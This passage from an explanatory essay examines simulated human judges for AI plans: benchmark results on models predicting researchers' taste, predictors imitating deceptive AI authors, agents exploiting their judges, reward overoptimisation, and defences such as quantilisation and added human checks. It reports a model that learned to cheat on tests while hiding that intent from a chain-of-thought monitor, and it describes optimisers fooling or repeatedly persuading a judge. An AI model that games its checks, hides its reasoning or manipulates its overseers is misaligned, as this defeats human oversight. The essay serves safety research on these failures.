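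In the main test, the prompt told each model to predict the taste of one specific researcher, "not your own". It included none of that researcher's past scores, only the group's general background and the scoring instructions that everyone had followed, so the model had to predict an individual's taste from a description of a profession.

Fable 5's result varied a lot with the kind of pair:

| Pairs | Fable 5 | Other researchers |
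|---|---|---|
| All 92 | 60% | 77% |
| 52 that exclude the four most frequent proposals | 62% | 70% |
| 74 in which the proposals answer different questions | 69% | 76% |
| 18 in which both proposals answer the same question | 31% | 82% |

The last two rows show Fable 5's accuracy when it could see the research questions. The models had the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. On the pairs with a shared question, 16 of the 19 models scored 36% or less, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models by 17 percentage points on average. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but judges normally compare answers to the same question. Feld, for example, has to choose between two plans for the same problem.

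### What 92 pairs can show

Baig and colleagues estimate that each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Its accuracy is probably below the researchers' and is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score 60% or more about 4% of the time. If 19 people did this, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one of them did as well as Fable 5. Models share many habits, so their scores aren't as independent as coin tosses, but the top score in a long list is still likely to be partly luck. Better evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the maximum.

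The estimate for humans is uncertain too. Agreement was 83% where another researcher had scored both proposals, but there were only 50 such pairs. For most of the others, the team had to compare one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. The estimate also depends on which pairs the team removed to stop a few proposals dominating. It ranged from 70% to 82% when the last of these removals were chosen at random.

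Three of the ten researchers supplied the answers counted as correct for 79 of the 92 pairs, and four supplied none. The benchmark therefore mostly measures agreement with three people's firm opinions. It can't show whether those opinions were right, because nobody has carried out the proposals and compared the results.

Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to help much. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, yet they scored only 51% and 48%, while the older Claude Opus 4.5 scored 54%. A score below chance, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41%, could mean that a model detects real differences between proposals but tends to pick the wrong one, as most of the models did on pairs with a shared question. With so few pairs, it could also be bad luck.

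A reader of the online summary by Baig and colleagues objected that the comparison with people was unfair. The researchers agreed with one another more often than chance only after discussing the proposals, and the models had no discussion. A team member conceded that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but still thought that a capable model should be able to make better use of its reasoning time than of a staged conversation.

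Another reader calculated that each researcher had spent about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion from either side.

### Whether it helps to call the model an expert

Baig and colleagues also tried the usual form of the invented expert, with a prompt that told each model it was "an expert AI-alignment research mentor" and should use its own taste. Averaged over the 19 models, accuracy was 52% both with this prompt and when the models had to predict a specific researcher. Claude Opus 5 did 11 points better as the invented mentor and Grok 4.5 did 8 points worse, but changes of that size could easily be noise.

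Both prompts included some role, so the experiment doesn't show whether a persona is better than none. It does allow a comparison between giving the model a role and giving it information. The team took the prompt about a specific researcher and added the scoring instructions, examples of the researchers' earlier scores and comments, or both.

| Information added to the prompt | Average accuracy of the 19 models |
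|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Scoring instructions | 52% |
| Examples | 54% |
| Instructions and examples | 55% |

Telling the model what the researchers were looking for seems to help a little, but changing its persona made no difference on average. The best single result was 66%, from Kimi K3 given both instructions and examples.

The examples did not always improve the models' reasoning. In one case, a model's reasoning described a researcher as usually giving 3s, marking down ideas that relied on synthetic data, and having lowered the score of a similar proposal after discussion. The model then predicted her new choice from that description. Unlike the invented mentor, this ties the prediction to a real person, but it copies a pattern in her marks and gives little evidence of whether a plan would work. Baig and colleagues considered rules based on such patterns flawed and left the examples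 out of the main test.

Other experiments have tested expert personas on questions with known answers. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, gave six models difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other academic subjects. Telling a model it was an expert in the subject generally made it no more accurate than giving it no persona. In *Principled Personas* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues tested nine models on 27 tasks and found that expert personas usually either helped or made no significant difference. But irrelevant details about the persona could lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. Adding details such as Feld's home town or favourite colour to make her more lifelike might therefore affect her verdicts.

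The results suggest that calling a capable model an "expert" rarely gives it abilities it wasn't already using. However, answering an exam question is different from judging a plan, and a persona could still help predict a person's preferences even if it adds no knowledge.

### Asking for a better researcher than anyone alive

If an ordinary expert isn't good enough, operators might prompt for a better one. For example, they could write the heading of a 2040 review in which Nora Feld looks back on how researchers solved the alignment problem and explains whether plan A or plan B was right. A model that predicts documents accurately should then produce the review that would follow.

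*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes what could go wrong. By 2040, AI systems may write many documents that carry a human's name. A good predictor would account for this, so it may predict what an AI would write. If the most likely AI author is misaligned, an accurate prediction will include that AI's attempts to mislead the reader. This can happen even if the predictor has no bad intentions, and making it more accurate doesn't help, because the deceptive text is the correct prediction.

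Asking for higher quality makes this more likely. Suppose the model expects AI systems to write 20% of the reviews published under researchers' names in 2040, and suppose an AI is ten times as likely as a person to write one as brilliant as the prompt describes. The probability that an AI wrote this review is then

(0.2 × 10) ÷ (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.71.

Adding "written entirely by a human" to the heading helps only a little, since a deceptive AI could add the same words. Hubinger and colleagues stress that a prompt gives the model only observations, such as the text of a web page, and not the fact that a human wrote it.

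A small version of this problem has already appeared in Claude Opus 4. Marks and colleagues began the model's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example from stories about dangerous AI. They think it extremely unlikely that training gave Claude this goal, and believe the model was filling in what goal such an AI would plausibly have. If so, a few words that imply a sinister author can be enough to make a model write as one, even after developers have trained it to be a helpful assistant.

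Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a model for texts from the near future or from situations in which advanced AI is unlikely to exist, for example because a disaster or an international agreement has halted its development. They also advise against asking for work far beyond human ability. The prompts in the TASTE experiment were fairly safe by these standards. They described real researchers with a few years' experience, who were to judge every proposal as if it were 1 February 2026. But a version of Feld from that date would depend on the operators to explain any newer method.

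## What happens when an optimiser works against the judge

The experiments on digital twins, predictors and personas mostly used questions that were not chosen to mislead them. An optimiser searches for plans with high scores, so it tends to find plans that the judge overrates. How much this matters depends on the optimiser's objective, the breadth of its search and the size of the judge's worst errors.

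### An agent that wants only a high score

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that nobody should build an AI agent whose goal is to get high scores from a judge. Suppose developers want diamonds, and their judge predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. If training works as intended, the agent will aim for the plan with the highest prediction. A plan that makes many diamonds would score well, but a plan that makes the judge overestimate the number might score higher, and the agent would then choose it.

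Turner illustrates the point with a mother and two imaginary versions of her son. One wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, and the other wants to work hard. At first they behave alike, and the second boy keeps studying throughout. As the first boy gets cleverer, he learns how his mother's judgement goes wrong. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so she unknowingly gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep her son near the teacher. Much later, he discovers that if he writes certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, his model of her returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

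The first boy consults a model of his mother in his head and never tampers with her, so the argument also covers judges that exist only as definitions. Turner's examples include a group of enhanced humans who think about each plan for 5,000 years and a superintelligent simulation of a whole civilisation. There are so many possible plans that Turner expects one of them to impair everyone who evaluates it and make them return an enormous score. Turner was about 95% confident that developers would not train a judge that was secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the judge was somewhat smarter.

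The argument is about what a trained agent wants. It doesn't apply to every use of scores in training, because rewarding an agent for collecting diamonds might teach it to value diamonds rather than rewards. It also doesn't apply to a person who thinks of five outings and picks the one that sounds most fun, because they aren't looking for one that only sounds fun.

Turner would prefer an agent that values diamonds directly, though such an agent could still make terrible mistakes. One reader, for example, imagined the hard-working boy asking a friend to perform brain surgery on him to cure his distraction. But the boy would not be searching for ways to fool himself, and if he could think about his own thinking, he would try to avoid doing so.

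### Whether the alternative is any easier

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, accepted that an agent might trick its judge but doubted that Turner's alternative was safer. Whoever gives the second boy his values might get them slightly wrong. The boy might come to value difficult challenges, enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Likewise, an AI that developers reward for diamonds might learn to value pictures of diamonds, or fill the universe with clear quartz. To prevent this, the developers would have to evaluate the agent's plans accurately during training, which would mean they already had a good judge.

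Another participant answered that an agent that values a judge's verdict needs the correct goal, just as an agent that values diamonds does, but also needs a judge that it can't exploit. Shah replied that both requirements come from the difficulty of evaluating plans, so solving that problem would meet both. A judge also has the advantage of being able to postpone decisions. If it doesn't know whether diamonds or sapphires matter more, it can give its highest score to a plan that helps it find out.

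Steven Byrnes made the related objection that an agent's idea of a diamond may differ from its programmer's. The agent may then find a plan that it sees as a clever way to make diamonds but that the programmer sees as exploiting a loophole. On this view, Turner's design only moves the conflict from inside the system to between the system and its programmer. Byrnes also thought Turner was really arguing against simple judges that nobody updates and that face a huge range of plans. After the two talked, Turner blamed unclear writing for the apparent disagreement and clarified that the argument concerns agents that mainly or only optimise the judge's output.

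It may also be impractical to do without a judge. A comment on *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities* argues that when an agent has no existing behaviour to copy and no way to practise with real feedback, it can make progress only by planning against a learned measure of success. Much AI safety research fits this description, because the result of a bad plan might arrive too late to learn from.

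None of these replies refutes Turner's narrower claim, because none explains how a judge could withstand a capable agent that wants only the judge's approval. But Shah has a good answer to Turner's recommendation to give up on judges, which is that developers need accurate evaluations to produce either kind of agent. A better simulation of Nora Feld would therefore be useful even to someone who followed Turner's advice.

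### A judge that approves one answer

One commenter found an exception to Turner's argument. A simulated civilisation could work out which program the AI ought to run before looking at any submission. It would then return 1 if the AI's plan exactly matched the text "run this program, then shut down", and 0 otherwise. A false plan couldn't persuade the civilisation, because it would only check whether the text matched.

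Turner agreed that this would work if simply comparing text were enough. The difficulty returns if the judge has to understand the submission, for example to decide whether a program in an unfamiliar language is the approved one or a dangerous imitation. An agent might also attack the computer that holds the text during the comparison.

For Feld, this would mean designing a complete research plan herself and approving only that plan. The optimiser could then carry out her plan but couldn't improve it. Turner thinks that such a list of approved answers is safe because the designers could have specified the answers themselves, and that the protection disappears when they want the AI to find an answer they couldn't have specified. The exception therefore suits a judge with an extremely long time to think, such as the Feld of Christiano's definition, much better than one with an afternoon.

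Another suggestion was to let the judge refuse. A reader said that if they were one of Turner's enhanced humans, they would spend the first 4,999 years improving themselves, then return an error if they still didn't feel able to evaluate the plan safely. Turner thought this would fail unless the whole procedure was perfectly robust. Refusing by default still seems sensible, because the optimiser then has to find a plan that the judge approves, not just one that confuses the judge.

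### The best of 1,000 plans

Turner's agent understands its judge and looks for weaknesses in it. A weaker optimiser generates plans at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Even this leads the judge to overrate the chosen plan somewhat, by an amount that can be calculated.

Suppose each plan's score is its true value plus an error:

score = true value + error.

Across all the plans, true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge's error is independent of true value and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The variances add up to 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so the scores have a standard deviation of √1.25 ≈ 1.12.

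The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score should be about 3.24 × 1.12 ≈ 3.6. True value accounts for 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and because the distributions are normal, it also accounts for 80% of a high score on average. The winning plan's expected true value is therefore about 2.9, and its expected error about 0.7. This overrating is called the *optimiser's curse*. It is mild here, since even a perfect judge would choose a plan worth only 3.24 on average.

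More searching makes the error larger but also finds better plans. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed, which means very large errors almost never happen. The last column of the table instead uses a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which extreme values are much more common. It is Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, scaled so that half of all errors lie within 0.34 of zero, as before.

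| Plans searched | Normal errors: expected error of the winner | Normal errors: expected true value | Heavy-tailed errors: expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, searching 100 plans helps, but searching 100,000 is hardly better than picking one at random. About one plan in 300 has an error above 5, but only about one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5, so a very high score is probably due to a mistake by the judge. As the optimiser examines more plans, its choice depends more on which plan has the largest error.

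An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the difference. If Feld compared her own scores with her simulation's on 50 random plans, there would be an 84% chance that no error exceeded 5. The test would show the same typical error as for a judge with normal errors.

So far, learned judges may be closer to the reassuring case. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the tails of existing *reward models*, which developers train to score another model's answers, and found results consistent with light-tailed errors. They warned that later sources of reward might be different. Nobody has made a similar measurement for an emulation of a person, and a human mind that one unusual argument can overwhelm would have heavy-tailed errors.

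### When scores rise and quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on optimising against a judge in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for a person. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

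One of their methods was to generate n answers and keep the one that the smaller judge scored highest. They measured how far this moved the language model from its original behaviour by

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n),

and found that the stand-in's score, compared with its starting point, roughly followed

true improvement = d(α − βd).

The numbers α and β depend on the smaller judge. Improvement is greatest at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that distance. Suppose a simulated Feld produces the most improvement when an optimiser keeps the best of ten plans (d ≈ 1.18). By the formula, the improvement would disappear when it kept the best of about 740 (d ≈ 2.37). Larger judges and more training data gave better results, so the useful range isn't fixed.

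The stand-in's verdict counted as correct by definition, so the experiment measured only errors in copying that verdict. The formula also describes small judges from 2022 and may not hold for modern ones.

More recent work suggests that updating the judge helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeatedly collected new preferences on the optimised model's answers and retrained the judge. Over successive rounds, the judge matched the true preferences more closely and over-optimisation decreased, but the gains in quality shrank. Updating a simulated Feld this way would require new verdicts from the real Feld in each round.

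A language-model judge that works well at first can fail when another model is optimised against it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by passing the tests without solving the problem. Its intention to cheat often appeared in its written reasoning, so GPT-4o, a weaker model, could detect the cheating by reading that reasoning. The researchers then trained the model with a penalty for reasoning that GPT-4o judged to reveal cheating. After enough of this training, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its reasoning no longer showed the intention and GPT-4o missed it.

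Plan B trains against a lie detector in much the same way. The experiment therefore supports Feld's preference for plan A, although it involved written reasoning rather than a lie detector.

Other researchers have shown repeatedly that deliberately crafted text can make language-model judges approve poor answers. Failures that arise in training are more worrying for a simulated judge because they don't require anyone to plan an attack. In the Mixtral experiment described earlier, for example, the agent learned to stay silent simply by optimising its score.

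### A perfect copy can still be persuaded

A perfect simulation of Feld would have no copying errors to exploit, but any argument that could mislead the real Feld could also mislead the simulation. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems persuaded real people more effectively than elite debaters did. Perfect emulations of those people would, by definition, have changed their minds to the same extent. Being well informed reduced the AI's advantage only slightly, so copying an expert doesn't solve the problem.

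The study shows how easily people change their opinions, but some of those changes may have been for the better, so it does not show how often an AI could persuade people of something false. A judge should change her mind in response to a good argument, but she needs to be able to tell it from a bad one that an optimiser has chosen for its effect on her.

Simulation makes persuasion easier in one respect. Suppose one in 1,000 of the arguments an optimiser can write would convince Feld to approve a dangerous plan. If it tried them on the real Feld, she would become suspicious long before it found the right one. But if operators reset the copy after every verdict, the optimiser can make 1,000 attempts, each on a Feld who thinks it is the first. The chance that at least one succeeds is

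1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and after 5,000 attempts it is over 99%. The winning argument would probably work on the real Feld too, so asking her to check the result might not reveal the mistake. Operators could partly restore her natural suspicion by telling each copy how many attempts came before.

Thinking for a long time is risky even without an optimiser. One participant in the discussion of Turner's argument pointed out that people join cults and adopt crazy ideologies even though they consider only a few ideas at a time. Turner replied that other people are usually promoting those ideas. The participant thought many of them came from people honestly trying to answer hard questions for themselves. If so, a copy of Feld that thinks for a thousand years could mislead herself, and an AI that searches through as many ideas as a whole society might mislead itself too.

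Some learned predictors, by contrast, don't follow arguments at all. A program that compares two plans on six numbers can't be persuaded, although the language model that produces the numbers might be. The program's weaknesses would be less like a person's and harder for Feld to anticipate. Personas may have both kinds of weakness, since they respond to arguments and, like digital twins, also make mistakes that their human counterparts would not.

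### Which defences stop what

Several defences prevent tampering but do nothing about exploitation. The table also lists the kind of judge for which each defence works worst.

| Defence | Effect on tampering | Effect on exploitation | Works worst for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining the judge mathematically or placing it in the past | Removes it if the definition picks out the right judge | None | Any judge that someone has to run |
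| An agent that plans by its current reward function | Removes the incentive | None | Predictors that keep learning |
| Short submissions in a fixed format | Little | Reduces it | Judges of complex plans |
| Limited search | Little | Reduces it | Cheap judges |
| Several judges | Makes it harder | Reduces it if their flaws differ | Personas that share one model |
| Checks by the real person | May reveal it | Reveals copying errors | Emulations whose originals have died |

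### Taking away the reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues' designs change how an agent chooses between possible futures. In one design, the agent scores every future with its current reward function. If rocks currently lose the agent a point in the grid world, a future full of rocks scores badly even if the agent would have changed that setting by then, so the agent has no reason to step on the square that changes it.

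An agent that acts to keep its present reward function guiding its later actions may stop the designers from correcting that function when it is wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that plans as though its reward function will never change, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent a correction.

Turner's first boy shows why the judge can still be exploited. He already rates imagined futures with his current model of his mother, and that model, unchanged, gives the scribbles a score of 10 million. An agent that used a frozen copy of Feld in the same way would look for a plan that the copy overrates, without altering her file.

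A frozen emulation or persona suits this design well, because operators can store it, back it up and check that nobody has altered it. A predictor that keeps learning from Feld's new choices is harder to protect, because the agent could change the next version of the judge by influencing those choices or the record of them. The design described earlier, in which the agent pursues what its user would have settled on under a harmless policy, deals with this kind of tampering. The agent can still exploit any errors in the resulting reward function.

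### Limiting what reaches the judge

Even a sealed-off judge has to read the plans, but operators can limit how much the optimiser can send. A form with ten yes-or-no boxes has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions, so the optimiser can at most find the best of those. A page of free text has more possible versions than anyone could search. Turner similarly expected little trouble when an agent has only a few possible actions, but serious trouble when each action can include three paragraphs of English.

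A form might be enough for a routine decision, but Feld could hardly judge an original research plan from ten boxes, and the form may leave out the details that make a plan dangerous. As a compromise, a separate system could rewrite each plan in plain language, at a fixed length and without trying to persuade. That system would then be part of the judge, however, and the optimiser might learn to exploit it.

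Limiting the search works in a similar way. Suppose one in a million of a generator's plans contains a dangerous flaw that Feld's copy would miss. If the optimiser draws 1,000 plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, the chance that it picks a flawed one is at most 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. If it draws a million plans, this upper bound rises to 100% and guarantees nothing.

Another method, called *quantilisation*, picks at random from the best-scoring plans instead of taking the highest-scoring one. If the optimiser picks from the top 1% of everything the generator could produce, it is at most 100 times as likely to pick a flawed plan as the generator is to produce one. In the example, the chance is at most one in 10,000, however many plans the optimiser considers. But the optimiser will also usually pass over an excellent plan. Turner also asks where a suitable generator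 would come from and how anyone would know which percentage to choose.

Both guarantees fail if the generator optimises for the judge's approval. Shah made this point about agents that consider only two or three plans. Considering few plans is no protection in itself, because something had to select those plans from all the others and might have selected them for their effect on Feld. The safest generator would probably be one that imitates ordinary research proposals and has never received the judge's scores.

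An expensive judge limits the search because the optimiser can afford few verdicts. An emulation running at human speed would cost an estimated $27,000 per verdict, so a budget of $1 million would buy 37. A learned predictor or persona is cheap enough for an optimiser to query millions of times, so its operators would have to impose a limit. They would also have to stop the optimiser from building its own copy of the judge to test answers on.

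### Adding judges and asking the real person

If four judges make independent, normally distributed errors, averaging their scores reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.25. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then has an expected error of about 0.2 instead of 0.7. Averaging is less useful when errors are heavy-tailed, because one judge's enormous error can still determine which plan scores highest.

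Taking the lowest score works better in that case. In the heavy-tailed example, one plan in 300 fools a single judge by more than 5 points. If three judges have completely separate weaknesses, only about one plan in 26 million fools all of them by that much. But if one plan in 10,000 contains an argument that works on every judge, adding a third judge, or even a hundred more, gives almost no extra protection.

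Copies of Feld all have her weaknesses, and personas of different people also share weaknesses with each other if they run on the same language model. A more varied panel might combine an emulation of one researcher, a predictor trained on another and a persona of a third. Its members would still share human beliefs, and taking the lowest of their scores would mean rejecting some good plans that only one judge had misunderstood. Turner advises against adding judges to a system whose agent wants to fool them, because the agent would look for plans that fool them all. Such plans are harder to find, however, and an optimiser of limited ability may not find one.

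The risk of exploitation also depends on how the system uses the judge's verdicts. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) says that an AI "helper" supervising a main system is more likely to be exploited if it directly supplies the main system's training signal, and less likely if the main system's goal is largely independent of the helper's output. A simulated Feld who inspects finished plans and can only stop them is therefore safer than one whose scores train the optimiser. The advantage shrinks if the optimiser detects that it is being inspected, or if its developers keep trying new versions until one passes.

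The real Feld can then check the plans that her copy approves, and she should spend her time on those with the highest scores. With the heavy-tailed errors described above, checking 50 random plans would take her 33 hours and probably reveal no error above 5, whereas checking the winner of a search through 1,000 plans would take 40 minutes and most likely reveal one. She should give her own verdict before she sees the copy's.

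If the person being simulated disagrees with her copy about a plan, the operators can look for other plans that the copy misjudged in the same way. She could also ignore the optimiser's explanation, run her own small experiment, or ask a colleague to argue against the plan, in case it fools both her and the copy. These checks are possible for a predictor or persona of a living person, but not for an invented expert or an emulation made by a fatal scan.
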